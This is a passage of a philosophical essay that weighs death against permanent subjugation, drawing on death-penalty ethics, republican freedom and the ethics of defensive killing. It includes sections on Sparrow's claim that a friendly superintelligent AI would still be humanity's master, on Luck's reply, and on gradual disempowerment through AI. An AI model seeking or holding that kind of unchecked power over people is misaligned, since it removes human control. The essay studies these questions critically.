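The difference is always 18.2 times the gap in value between a free year and a captive one, so permanence adds more harm the worse captivity is. These figures assume that a freed captive recovers completely. If captivity has damaged her so much that a free year is worth only 0.35 to her, the chance of release barely brings D up to zero.

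Permanence affects expected value, but it is not an extra harm added to the bad years. Suppose two women each spend 50 years in the same bondage. The regime might have released the first in any year but never did, while the second had no chance of release. Looking back, both futures were worth −10, and if the women had the same beliefs about their prospects, it is hard to see how the second suffered more. But a rescuer who could free only one of them at the start would have had good reason to choose the second, because the first might have been released anyway.

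### Punishments that nobody can undo

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether a harm is worse for being irrevocable in connection with the death penalty. Mill defended hanging but granted weight to the objection that if a court executes an innocent person, nobody can correct the mistake or make reparation. He replied that English courts could make such mistakes extremely rare, partly because the horror of hanging made juries more careful, but he called the objection "invincible" where people cannot trust the courts. To keep correction possible, he also wanted judges to recommend a lesser sentence whenever something in a case remained unexplained. That sentence was hard labour for life, which he had described as a living tomb. It could be better than hanging for a man who might be innocent, because he could still get out, but that reason disappears under a regime that never reopens a case.

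In 1984 the philosopher Michael Davis argued that execution is no less revocable than prison. *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (Yost 2011) explains that Davis distinguishes two kinds of revocation. Absolute revocation would put a person back exactly where she was before the punishment, which is impossible after either a month in prison or an execution. Substantial revocation requires only enough compensation. The state must either do everything in its power for the victim, provided this is far from negligible, or do enough for him to say that the compensation made the punishment worth it. Davis thinks that even the dead can be compensated in this way, because people have interests that outlive them. In Yost's example, a terminally ill father works two jobs so that his daughter can go to college, and the state executes him for a murder he did not commit. It later clears his name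 and pays his daughter a million dollars, which does more for his main purpose in life than he could have done by living.

Philosophers disagree about whether this benefits the father. George Pitcher, who believes that events after death can harm or benefit a person, imagines a neighbour burning a dead philosopher's unpublished life's work. Pitcher thinks the fire harms the philosopher as he was when alive, because it makes it true that his great project was going to fail. Walter Glannon replies that a harm has to change someone's body or mind. James Stacey Taylor accepts that the fire thwarts the philosopher's interest, but says Pitcher has not shown that this harms the philosopher.

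Yost leaves that dispute open because he thinks compensation alone cannot revoke a punishment. A state could pay a wrongly convicted woman generously and still keep her in her cell. To revoke her punishment, it must also give her back control over her life, by which Yost means the ability to guide her actions by her own aims. The state can do this only while she is alive.

By Yost's test, permanent disempowerment is as irrevocable as execution, since the victim never regains control. Yost accepts that some punishments other than execution are irrevocable, such as long solitary confinement combined with torture, which may destroy a person's ability to direct her own life. Comfortable guardianship resembles the case of the innocent prisoner who gets generous payments but never leaves her cell. If a ward said that the comforts made up for her loss of control, Davis would be satisfied, but Yost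 would answer that the ruler still had not returned what he took.

Cholbi doubts that even release gives a prisoner back control over his life. The Japanese boxer Iwao Hakamada was 32 when a court sentenced him to death in 1968, and he left prison at 77. He had missed most of what people do with an adult life and had developed a psychotic illness. Cholbi argues that control over his few remaining years did not compare to the control he would have had over his whole life, because what a person can do with the future depends on what she has been able to build so far. A court exonerated Hakamada in 2024. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Japanese Exoneree Awarded $1.4 Million in Compensation* (2025), he then received about 217 million yen for 46 years of wrongful imprisonment. That is about $30,000 a year, and it is hard to believe anyone would say the money made those years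 worth it.

The standard example gives a similar result. If Thomas's captors confine him at 30 and free him at 78, his future is worth 11.6, compared with 10 if they never free him. By then, most of the loss is irreversible, so a long captivity that ends this late is only slightly less bad than a permanent one.

Cholbi also argues that death would not be worse than prison even if it were the only irrevocable punishment. He compares a very serious harm that someone could revoke with a much milder one that nobody could. If someone does revoke the serious harm, the milder one is worse. But if nobody does, he sees no reason why the possibility of revoking the serious harm should make it less bad. Courts may have good reason to prefer punishments they can revoke, since they sometimes convict innocent people. Cholbi thinks this reason concerns whether courts may impose a harm, not how bad the harm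 is for the person who suffers it.

He seems right about harms that are already over, as the two women's 50 years in bondage suggest. But a rescuer has to choose before she knows how a captivity will end, so the possibility of release affects how much she should expect each captive to lose. It matters only to the extent that someone is likely to act on it. If officials could free a prisoner but never will, his prospects are no better than if they couldn't.

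### Hopelessness and the right to hope

Knowing that there is no way out can be a harm in itself, because a captive may feel it every day. D already includes this harm if each year's score reflects how she feels. The release calculation left it out by giving a year of bondage the same score with or without a chance of freedom. Suppose instead that hope raises the score for a year of harsh bondage from −0.2 to −0.1. With the 2 per cent chance of release, D is then 15 instead of 11.8. Permanence now lowers D by 25 points, from 15 to −10, and despair accounts for 3.2 of them. A captive who wrongly believed she might go free would still spend all 50 years in bondage, but those years would be worth −5 instead of −10.

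Courts have treated the loss of hope as serious. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may not sentence people to life without parole for non-homicide crimes they committed as juveniles. States don't have to release these offenders, but must give them a real opportunity to earn release. Two years later, in *Miller v. Alabama*, the Court repeated its earlier comparison of these sentences with the death penalty, saying that imprisoning someone until he dies alters the rest of his life "by a forfeiture that is irrevocable". The Court also thought the sentence especially harsh for juveniles because they will almost inevitably serve more years than adults would, but that reason concerns the sentence's length rather than its permanence.

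The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2013, in a case that Douglas Vinter and two other prisoners brought against the United Kingdom. All three were serving whole life orders, under which a prisoner normally stays in prison until he dies. The Court held that every life sentence must allow for review and offer some prospect of release. Releasing only prisoners who were terminally ill or physically incapacitated was not enough, since it might just mean that a man died in a hospice instead of a cell. Judge Power-Forde wrote in a separate opinion that even people who have done terrible things "retain the right to hope" that they may one day have atoned (quoted in Pettigrew).

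The judgment is weaker evidence about how much hopelessness hurts. Two of the men submitted psychologists' reports that described depression, despair and a deterioration in their personalities. But the Court held that a whole life sentence without review breaches the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment from the day a judge imposes it, and did not base its decision on how much the men had suffered. Judge Villiger dissented on this point, because the Court had not asked whether each man's suffering was severe enough for the ban to apply. The ruling therefore supports the view that denying a person all hope is degrading, which could be true even if the person were fairly content.

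Some of the Court's reasons do not apply to Thomas. It worried that a prisoner whose sentence nobody can review can never atone for his crime, but Thomas has done nothing wrong. Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture made a criticism that fits him better. It objected that Swiss law let the state lock up certain offenders until scientific advances made it possible to treat them, so nothing they did in prison could bring their release closer. Similarly, a captive with a 2 per cent yearly chance of being liberated by a foreign army has as many expected years of freedom as one with a 2 per cent yearly chance of earning parole, but he can do nothing to improve his chances.

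A legal prospect of release may also have little effect in practice. In *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), the European Court accepted the British system after English judges had clarified that the minister must release a prisoner whose detention is no longer justified. At the time of the hearing, 56 people were serving whole life sentences, and the government had released no one serving one since the Vinter judgment. If each prisoner had a 2 per cent chance of release a year, about one release a year would be expected. A few years without a release can't prove that the chance was zero, but they give little reason to put it at 2 per cent.

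Certainty might even make captivity easier to bear. A prisoner who knows he will never leave can put his effort into the friendships and routines within his reach, while one who expects every spring to go free may keep putting his life off, and is disappointed every year. Beccaria's point about habit suggests the same, and Cholbi's account of prisoners who face one postponed execution after another shows how cruel uncertainty can be. So knowing the truth may not always lower D.

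We also can't judge whether death or captivity is worse from hopelessness alone. Michael Selsor, whom Oklahoma executed in 2012, said the only difference between a death sentence and life without parole was whether the state killed him now or later. Cholbi agrees that the two may be equally hopeless but denies that this makes them equally severe. A prisoner with no hope of release may still have friends, books and 40 more years, and Maria will have none of these.

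### Two kinds of finality

Death is final in Kamm's sense that everything is then over for the person, and it is also irreversible. Once the regime has executed Maria, nobody can free her or apologize to her. If permanence added a fixed amount to a harm, it would add that amount to both fates and leave their order unchanged. Survival normally has the advantage that things may still get better. Permanent disempowerment removes the chance of regaining freedom, so we have to judge the captive's remaining life by what it will contain. For a comfortable ward, that life is still worth 45, far above zero. Permanence therefore makes disempowerment worse than death only when the captivity is so bad that only the hope of getting out kept D above zero.

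Even under permanent rule, the way rulers treat people can change. Thomas might never regain control of his life but get a kinder governor after 20 years of harsh bondage. If his next 30 years are worth 0.2 each, his future adds up to 2 instead of −10, so it is worth living.

Treatment can also get worse, so permanence adds more harm under a benevolent ruler than the 1.8 points in the table suggest. Suppose a ward lives comfortably for 20 years, and then a cruel successor keeps her in harsh bondage for the remaining 30. Her future is worth 18 − 6, or 12, instead of the 45 it would be worth if the first ruler stayed kind and in power for all 50 years. A free person who sees this coming may be able to vote the successor out or leave the country, but the ward can do neither. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a successor would lower her expected D by 3.3.

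### Doubt about whether a regime is permanent

In practice nobody can be sure that a regime will last forever. The Nazis promised a Reich of a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. Rulers have a reason to say their regime will last, because people who expect it to fall are more likely to resist.

Suppose a 30-year-old captive in harsh bondage thinks there is an even chance that the regime is unbreakable. If it is breakable, she has the 2 per cent yearly chance of release. Her future is worth −10 if the regime is unbreakable and 11.8 if it is breakable. The average is 0.9, so her future is just worth living. It stays above zero as long as she thinks there is at least a 46 per cent chance that the regime is breakable.

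Her estimate should change with time. If she is still in bondage at 50, she has some evidence that nobody ever gets out, and the chance that the regime is breakable falls from 50 to about 40 per cent. She has only 30 years left in which she could be free. Those years are worth −6 if the regime is unbreakable and 2.7 if it isn't, which gives an expected value of about −2.5. A captivity that was worth enduring at the start can become worse than death in expectation simply because it has lasted so long.

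Doubt of this kind gives people a reason to avoid decisions they can't take back. Imagine that a regime will execute a prisoner tomorrow unless she accepts harsh bondage for life. There is a one-in-ten chance that the regime will fall in exactly five years and free her. If it doesn't fall then, it will last for the rest of her life. Accepting bondage for good is worth −4.6 to her, so on these numbers execution is better. Now suppose the regime offers to postpone her execution for five years, which she must spend in bondage, and then let her choose again. The five years in bondage are worth −1, and a one-in-ten chance of 45 free years is worth 4.5. If the regime survives, she can refuse further bondage, so the offer is worth 3.5. Postponement is better for her than either final choice because she can find out whether the regime will last before she decides. Many captives have no such option,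 since a master who forces people to live in bondage will not let them reconsider.

A rescuer may also be uncertain which of the two fates is worse. Yost (2023), in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, argues that judges who are unsure of the right sentence should risk punishing someone too lightly rather than risk punishing him too harshly in a way that nobody can remedy. He thinks this rules out every death sentence, because even a judge who is justifiably confident may be wrong and have no way to tell. The rule is about what legal institutions owe to people they punish, but a rescuer could adapt it. If she saves Maria and later decides that Thomas had the stronger claim, she may still be able to go back for him, whereas if she saved Thomas first, she could never go back for Maria.

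That reason for saving Maria depends on someone being able to free Thomas later. In the original case no one can, so leaving him behind is as final as letting Maria die, and the rule doesn't favour either of them. If the rescuer only suspects that his captivity is permanent, she has some reason to save Maria first, and that reason grows stronger as it becomes more likely that someone will be able to reach Thomas while he still has many years to live.

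## Wrongs of subjugation that are not losses of well-being

On the standard numbers, a ward under comfortable guardianship loses only 5, while she would lose 50 by dying. Someone could accept both figures and still think they leave out what is wrong with her situation. She eats well, sees her friends and will probably live to 80, but only because her ruler allows it. If she can object to that dependence in itself, part of her claim is missing from D, and guardianship may be more than a tenth as serious as death.

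Her objection to being ruled would have to be very serious to make her claim as strong as the dying person's. Let S be the weight of a subject's complaint about having a ruler, and K the weight of a dying person's complaint about having a killer, both apart from any lost well-being. The subject's claim is then F − D + S, and the dying person's is F + K. The subject has the stronger claim only if S − K is greater than D, which is 10 for lifelong confinement, 30 for political subjection and 45 for comfortable guardianship. Nobody can measure S or K, but showing that ruling a person wrongs her is not enough. Killing her also wrongs her, so ruling her would have to be a much greater wrong, apart from lost well-being. If self-government is already part of what makes a year good, S must not include its loss again.

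### A kind master

Critics of benevolent rule often draw on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) builds on Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as one in which every option is an open door. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open but could shut any of them at will. The person can go wherever she likes, but the doorkeeper is still in charge. Pettit concludes that freedom requires the absence of domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

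According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), one agent dominates another in a choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will, for instance by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. A free person, on this account, has secure control over the choices that matter most in her society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. She has enough security if she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear their power or defer to it. A slave with a kind master fails this "eyeball test", and so does the comfortable ward, even if neither is aware of it. Someone who learns years later that another person had this power over her was still unfree during those years.

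Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues that the cases Pettit describes as unfreedom without interference, such as the slave of a kind master, do involve interference. That seems right about comfortable guardianship, since the ruler has taken away the ward's option of replacing him. This interference makes the ward's complaint easier to explain but does not make it more serious.

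A kind master is troubling partly because he may stop being kind. D can include that risk, as it did when a one-in-ten chance of a cruel successor lowered it by 3.3. If the ruler were certain to stay kind, the ward could expect as good a life as if he had no power to harm her, but Pettit would still call her unfree. Her remaining complaint is about her position in relation to her ruler. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, bases a similar complaint on inferiority. He thinks every person has a claim against being set beneath another in a social hierarchy, and he suspects that our dislike of it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals.

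Under Pettit's theory, the ward is unfree, but her complaint is no stronger than Maria's, because the regime has the same power over Maria and uses it to take away every option she has.

### Friendly AI as a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to AI. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, so even a friendly AI would leave people unfree.

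Sparrow compares an AI that interferes only in people's interests to a benevolent dictator. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be more like a good government, but citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not satisfy him if the AI were still able to. He also expects people to pander to the AI, as cats and dogs work to please their owners. In the eighteenth century, Mary Wollstonecraft made a similar observation about marriage. In the example IEET's *Freedom* takes from Pettit, a wife who has won over a kindly husband may always get her way, but she still acts only with his permission.

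Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the argument also implies that we should want God not to exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Luck thinks that people who would welcome a perfectly good God should stop wanting maximal freedom. He imagines that humanity becomes so decadent and fearful that it decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, an AI that cannot act against human interests lets this happen. In another, an AI that can act against them stops it. Luck prefers the second future, and concludes that people should want to be free from every ruler except one who would interfere only when it was right to do so. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' power over their children would destroy the intimacy and care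 that children need.

These cases don't quite fit the ward. The AI in Luck's story stops people from committing an atrocity, but the ward threatens nobody, and children eventually outgrow their parents' authority. The comparison with God is more useful for judging how much weight S should have. A person might agree that God's existence would leave her unfree in Pettit's sense, but she would hardly think it nearly as bad for her as being murdered. If dependence alone had a weight of 45, it would be reasonable for her to think it was nearly that bad. A believer could reply that a creator, unlike a usurper, has rightful authority over her, so the analogy is only suggestive.

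Sparrow does not equate life under a friendly AI with death either. He calls it a disaster for human freedom and a strong reason to reconsider AI research, but allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

### Why people may not sell themselves into slavery

According to an older tradition, freedom is so important that nobody can give it up, even by choice. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people cannot consent to slavery because a master may kill his slave at will. No one has that power over his own life, so no one can give it to somebody else. Locke made an exception for a man who has done something that deserves death. His captor may delay killing him and use him as a slave instead. Locke held that this does the captive no injury,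 because he can bring on his own death by resisting if he finds slavery worse than dying.

Locke argues that slavery is terrible because it exposes people to being killed at will, so his argument cannot easily show that slavery is worse than killing. His exception, which lets someone with a right to kill a man enslave him instead, even suggests that killing is worse. If enslaving a man were by its nature the greater wrong, a right to kill him would not include a right to enslave him. Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected the exception in *The Social Contract* (1762), arguing that a victor has no right to kill enemies who have surrendered and so cannot sell them their lives in return for their freedom.

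Rousseau also replied to the idea that subjects might be content under an absolute ruler. He wrote that people can live calmly in dungeons too, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived calmly while they waited for him to eat them. The example shows that calm is not enough for a good life, but the cave is so horrible because the Cyclops is going to kill the Greeks.

Rousseau's deeper objection is that a person who renounces freedom renounces her humanity, because her actions have no moral character if she has no will of her own. Kant thought a contract to give up one's freedom contradicts itself, because the slave would cease to be a person and so would have no duty to keep it. But real slaves do not stop being persons. *Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick 2014) points out that slaveholding societies held slaves responsible for crimes and punished them, which makes sense only if slaves are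 moral agents. If slavery did end moral agency, it would be like death in that respect, but no worse. Kant condemned suicide partly because it destroys a moral agent.

Mill gave another reason in *On Liberty* (1859). The law normally respects people's choices for the sake of their liberty, but a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of that liberty. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free" (quoted in Sneddon 2001, *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*). The same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to death, after which a person makes no choices.

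Sneddon thinks Mill was wrong to appeal to freedom, because freedom is only a means to what matters most, which is self-rule, the ability to reflect on how to live and to shape one's life accordingly. On this view, people have a right to self-rule because they have certain mental capacities. An enslaved person has the same capacities as her master, so granting him the right and denying it to her treats equals unequally. She cannot sign the right away, because she would still have those capacities after signing.

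Frederick is more permissive. In the contracts he considers, the slave must obey every command, only the owner can end the arrangement, and the owner may use force. He thinks some people might flourish under these terms, because they take pride in perfect service or find making decisions so frightening that even a poor master would be a relief. Since people have to learn by trial and error what life suits them, he would enforce slavery contracts for a fixed term. He rejects lifelong contracts because a person may be wrong about herself and needs to be able to correct the mistake. Few people would accept even fixed-term slavery, but Frederick may be right that some would welcome a ruler, and for them S could be close to zero. His objection to lifelong contracts applies at least as strongly to death, since a dead person can't correct a mistake.

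### Slavery as social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson came closest to treating slavery as a form of death. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of dozens of slaveholding societies, he described slavery as permanent and violent domination of people who have no honour and no recognised ties of birth. He called the loss of those ties natal alienation. A slave did not exist as a member of society in the sense that the law and the community recognised no claim of hers on her parents or children. She might love them, but a master could sell any of them away.

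Patterson also found that slavery typically began as a substitute for death, often for a captive in war. He called it a conditional commutation, because the master could still kill a slave who stopped submitting. The master's power therefore again rests on the threat of killing, which is worse than enslavement.

Social death describes some subjugated people much better than others. Thomas comes close to it if officials decide whom he may see and never let him have a family. People in political subjection keep their marriages and neighbours, and a comfortable ward may have a rich social life. The idea may also exaggerate what happened to slaves, who, unlike the dead, could still have social ties. The historian Vincent Brown objected in 2009 that scholars had come to treat social death as a description of how slaves lived, when slaves went on mourning their dead and forming new communities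 even on slave ships.

### Having a ruler and no longer being an agent

Anyone who thinks subjugation is worse than death because it takes away freedom has to explain why having no freedom would be better than having a little. A captive can at least think, remember, pray, make friends and disobey in small ways. The bioethicist Richard Doerflinger raised this basic difficulty against people who defend assisted suicide by appealing to freedom. He argued that they cannot also hold that a slave is worse off than a corpse. As Sneddon reports, he thought this would mean valuing limited freedom less than none.

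A subject's complaint might be stronger than a murder victim's because a ruler wrongs her every day for decades, while a killer wrongs his victim once. But even if killing added no wrong beyond the lost well-being, a kind ruler's daily wrongs over 50 years would have to count for more than 45 good years of life, or on average more than nine-tenths of a good year for each year of his rule. This view also implies that if the ruler killed his subject after ten years, he would replace a greater complaint with a smaller one. Yet sparing her 40 more years of his rule would hardly be a defence of the killing.

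A better answer is that a ruler makes his subject take part in her own subjection. She has to work for him, guess what he wants and watch what she says, and a dead person can't be made to do any of this. The difference matters most when captors force people to hurt others. A prisoner who must beat other prisoners, or inform on her own family, may reasonably think that death would at least have kept her from doing so. Harsh bondage often involves forced participation of this sort, but comfortable guardianship need not. A ruler who needs nothing from his subjects has little reason to put them to work, and a ward who does not have to please him can spend her days on her own projects.

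Unlike someone who has been killed, a slave is also still there for others to insult. Sneddon argues that the right to self-rule ends at death because the capacities behind it end, whereas a slave keeps those capacities and others deny her what she is due because of them. That explains why a person can sometimes choose to die without wronging herself but cannot sell herself into slavery without doing so. It does not make murder a lesser wrong than enslavement. Sneddon himself says that a murderer violates his victim's self-rule by making a choice that only she has a right to make. Similarly, a thief who burns what he stole is no longer keeping it from its owner, but the owner's complaint is just as serious.

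Sneddon finds something deeply respectful in freeing a slave on his deathbed, even though the slave will never be able to use his freedom. Most people would probably agree. But suppose someone could either bring a dying slave the papers that free him, an hour before he dies, or save a stranger from drowning. She should surely save the stranger. Recognizing a person's status is worth something even if it comes too late to change his life, but it seems to be worth much less than a life.

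### Permanent unconsciousness

Killing ends a person's agency and her life together, so it is hard to tell which loss gives her the stronger complaint. Suppose the regime holds a third prisoner, Anna, also 30. Nurses keep her clean and safe, but the regime drugs her so that she sleeps until she dies at 80 and never thinks or chooses again.

Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, argues that making someone unconscious until death is as wrong as killing her, if she loses the same amount of conscious life. Hanser and Kamm disagree, because a killer also ends his victim's bodily life or her existence. Karhu replies by comparing two brain injuries. One destroys the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible. The other leaves those parts intact but damages a network in the brainstem, so they will never work again. On some theories of personal identity, only the first injury ends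 the person's existence. But it would be very odd to think an attacker acted less wrongly because he damaged the brainstem instead.

Karhu also denies that killing is worse because it is irreversible. He thinks it would be no less wrong if a drug could revive the victim but its only owner would certainly never use it. If Karhu is right on both points, Anna has as strong a complaint as Maria even though Anna is still alive, and most of what is wrong with killing is the loss of conscious life, including the agency that goes with it.

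Anna's case creates a problem for any view that measures subjection by domination alone. Pettit holds that we can sensibly ask whether a person is free to take an option only if she is capable of taking it. Anna cannot do anything, so on this view nobody dominates her choices, and a ruler could stop dominating his subjects by drugging them all. Pettit would reject this, because he thinks freedom requires both the capacity to choose and the absence of a master. Once capacity counts too, death and permanent sleep look much worse than having a kind ruler.

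Suppose officials can wake Anna, but only into comfortable guardianship. If guardianship were worse than the loss of all agency, waking her would strengthen her complaint. It seems far more plausible that she would have a complaint if they left her asleep. A sceptic could say that she would have that complaint only because guardianship gives her 45 units of well-being and sleep gives her none.

To set that aside, compare Anna with a captive whose good and bad experiences balance, so that his D is also zero. Some people would rather sleep for 50 years than spend them at another's command for no net gain. Others would value the chance to think, love and resist, even if it brought as much misery as joy. Here a small difference between the two wrongs could decide whose claim is more serious. A moderate difference could do the same for lifelong confinement, where D is only 10. For comfortable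 guardianship, the difference would have to be more than four times as large as for confinement.

### How wrong an act is and how strong a claim is

People who call enslavement as bad as murder may mean that the enslaver's act is as wrong as the murderer's, and they could be right about that without settling whom to rescue. McMahan holds that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their ages and however much each loses. Karhu rejects this view but notes that its supporters can still say that someone forced to kill either a young person or an old one should kill the old one. On their view, each killing would be equally hard to justify on its own, but the young person has more at stake.

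A court could reasonably punish a man who enslaved someone for decades more severely than a man who killed in a moment of anger, but a rescuer has to ask what will happen to each victim if she doesn't help. Suppose officials keep one prisoner locked up out of racial hatred and another because of a clerical error that no one will ever correct. If both live in the same conditions and neither knows why he is being held, the hatred makes the officials' conduct much worse, but it adds little or nothing to the first prisoner's need for rescue.

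That does not reduce S to zero. Living at another's mercy happens to the subject, so it can count in her claim even if her ruler means well. His contempt or greed mainly affects how wrongly he acts, rather than how strong her claim is. People who feel that slavery must be as serious as murder are probably reacting partly to the slaveholders' wrongdoing, which does not help the rescuer choose between Maria and Thomas.

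### Subjection without a wrongdoer

Gradual disempowerment may be nobody's fault, because each decision to hand work over to AI can be reasonable at the time. Suppose that at the end Thomas still has his home and his friends, but his vote changes nothing and nobody needs his labour. On the standard numbers he has lost 20 in well-being, as much as he would under a dictator who imposed political subjection. The part of his claim to help that is based on this loss remains, although no one has wronged him.

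Whether Thomas can also complain of domination depends on who now has power over him. Pettit holds that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree, while accidents and natural obstacles reduce what a person is able to do. If no one can interfere with Thomas at will, he has lost capacity but is not dominated. But economic change can also give someone that power over him. A company that could cut off his income whenever it liked would dominate him even if it had acquired that power innocently, and it might start to wrong him by keeping it. Pettit adds that the dominating agent must know about its power, since an agent unaware of its means of interfering cannot really use them. So it may be unclear whether an AI system dominates anyone, or whether only the people who run it do.

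Kolodny's complaint about inferiority fits these cases even less well. He thinks only individual human beings in real relationships can stand above or below one another, so a person can't rank below a corporation or, presumably, a machine. Thomas might still complain about the few people who own the machines, if he has to deal with them as his superiors.

A death can also happen without a wrongdoer. If a rockfall, rather than a firing squad, threatens Maria, she has no complaint against a killer, but she needs rescue just as much. If nobody dominates Thomas either, S and K are both zero, and whose claim is stronger depends on D alone.

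## Killing and dying to avoid subjugation

Many people have killed or died resisting kidnappers and invaders to avoid living under someone else's control. If a loss is worth killing or dying to prevent, it may seem about as serious as death, and Thomas's claim would then be as strong as Maria's. Lawyers and philosophers have worked out in some detail which losses people may kill to prevent, and researchers have asked Ukrainians at war how many deaths they would accept to stay free.

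### What people may kill to prevent

The Model Penal Code, a model for American states' criminal laws, permits deadly force in self-defence only against death, serious bodily injury, forcible rape or kidnapping (section 3.04(2)(b)), as Lazar notes in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*. The list includes one loss of liberty, kidnapping, which would cover a gang that drags someone off to harsh bondage or lifelong confinement, but it does not include losing the vote.

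The British philosopher David Rodin draws a similar line in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* explains that he thinks people may use lethal force only to protect central rights, which include the rights not to be killed, maimed or enslaved. He considers purely political rights, including the right to live in an independent country, to be lesser rights. In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, Rodin also counts torture, rape and long-lasting displacement from one's home among the threats that justify killing. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan includes captivity for a significant or indefinite period among these threats.

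These lists set a threshold, and harms above it can differ greatly in size. Losing a hand is also above it, yet nearly everyone would give up a hand to stay alive. Suppose a kidnapper plans to hold a woman in bearable confinement for a year and then let her go. On the standard numbers she would lose 0.8, compared with 50 if she died. She is still permitted to kill him if nothing else will stop him.

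McMahan mentions a much more extreme case, in which the German Supreme Court in 1920 acquitted a farmer who had shot two thieves as they fled his orchard with stolen fruit. The court relied on the doctrine that right need never yield to wrong. Most people would find this verdict appalling, but even its defenders did not have to believe that the fruit was worth as much as a life.

### Liability and the rescue test

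A victim may do more harm than she prevents because her attacker is liable, meaning that by wrongfully threatening her he has lost his right not to be harmed in defence against that threat. Lazar describes a common view that the more culpable an attacker is, the less his interests count. Suppose the attacker is also 30, with 50 good years ahead of him, and his interests count at a fraction q of their normal weight. Killing him is proportionate if 50 × q is no greater than what his victim would lose.

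Killing to prevent lifelong confinement is permissible only if q is 0.8 or less. The limit is 0.4 for political subjection, 0.1 for comfortable guardianship, and 0.016 for the one-year kidnapping. So we can infer little about how bad a loss is from a permission to kill to prevent it, unless we also know how heavily to discount the attacker's life. Many philosophers would also reject this arithmetic, because they think an attacker's rights matter as well as how much he stands to lose.

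The lack of a permission to kill can be just as misleading. Invading soldiers are often conscripts in their early twenties whose government has lied to them and will punish them if they refuse to fight. McMahan thinks these conditions reduce how much harm they are liable to suffer. If it is wrong to kill such soldiers to prevent a harsh occupation, the reason may be that they are barely to blame, not that the occupation would be easy to bear.

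Replacing the attacker with a bystander removes the question of blame, but it does not settle whether captivity is less bad than death. If a rescuer can free Thomas only by blowing up a wall, and the explosion will kill a passer-by, she should not do it. But she also should not kill a passer-by to save Maria's life. On Lazar's account, bystanders have rights that protect them even when the harm prevented would be slightly greater than the harm done, so killing one of them requires saving a greater number of people from something comparably serious.

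The choice between Maria and Thomas is the cleaner test because only their claims need to be compared. Both are innocent, so the rescuer does not have to discount anyone's interests for wrongdoing. Helping either one harms nobody, so she would not violate anyone's right against being killed. She also has nothing of her own at stake, unlike a victim who fights back and may be entitled to favour herself.

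Lazar's example shows how the two kinds of test differ. A woman has an accident outside a man's house, and her car blocks his way to the polling station. He may not injure her to clear a path, and Lazar thinks this is still true if it happens at every election for the rest of his life. Lazar concludes that even long-term loss of the vote does not justify killing innocent people. But the man's duty not to hurt her might explain this by itself, even if her claim were no stronger than his. Suppose instead that a stranger can either pull the woman from her burning car or get the man his vote back for life. The stranger should save the woman, which does show that her claim is stronger. But political subjection takes away more than a vote, so this comparison only partly settles how serious it is compared with death.

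### Invasions that need not kill anyone

Rodin's best-known argument concerns a bloodless invasion, in which a foreign army intends to annex part of a country and will use force only against people who resist. If everyone gives way, nobody dies and nobody is enslaved, but the inhabitants lose political rights. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* reports that Rodin holds people may not kill to prevent this. International law gives every state a right to defend itself against armed attack, so his conclusion would overturn a rule most people take for granted.

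Rodin supports his view by comparing a country with Cadbury, a chocolate company that had been independent since 1824. Its Quaker founders' values had shaped the firm and the model village it built for its workers. In February 2010 the American food company Kraft took over Cadbury, and within a day the chairman, chief executive and chief finance officer had left. Many people regretted the loss of a community with its own character, but nobody thought of defending it with guns. Rodin infers that the value of a self-governing community is not enough to justify killing.

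The comparison is fairly convincing about the loss of a shared way of life, but weaker about the loss of protection against a ruler. An employee who dislikes the new owners can resign, while the subjects of a permanent regime may have nowhere to go. A state can also, as Rodin himself points out, take a person's property, liberty and life, and force her to fight, whereas Kraft could do none of this to Cadbury's staff.

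McMahan discusses a wider class of cases, which he calls lesser aggression, in which the aggressors want territory, resources or political control and will kill only if their victims resist. One example comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Moon Is Down*, in which an occupying colonel wants a town's coal and tells the mayor that he would much rather avoid violence. Political subjection counts as lesser aggression only if people's private lives go on. An indefinite occupation with martial law, curfews and tight limits on emigration would not count. Thomas's fate is therefore much worse than anything in this class.

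McMahan thinks people may sometimes kill to stop lesser aggression, though less often than most people assume. His main example is the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain fought to recover islands that Argentina had seized. About 1,800 people lived there, and Argentine rule would probably have changed their daily lives little. The war killed 650 Argentine servicemen. McMahan allows that this may have been proportionate but says that killing 100,000 would not have been. Each islander would have lost the same amount under Argentine rule in either case, so the size of that loss cannot explain the difference.

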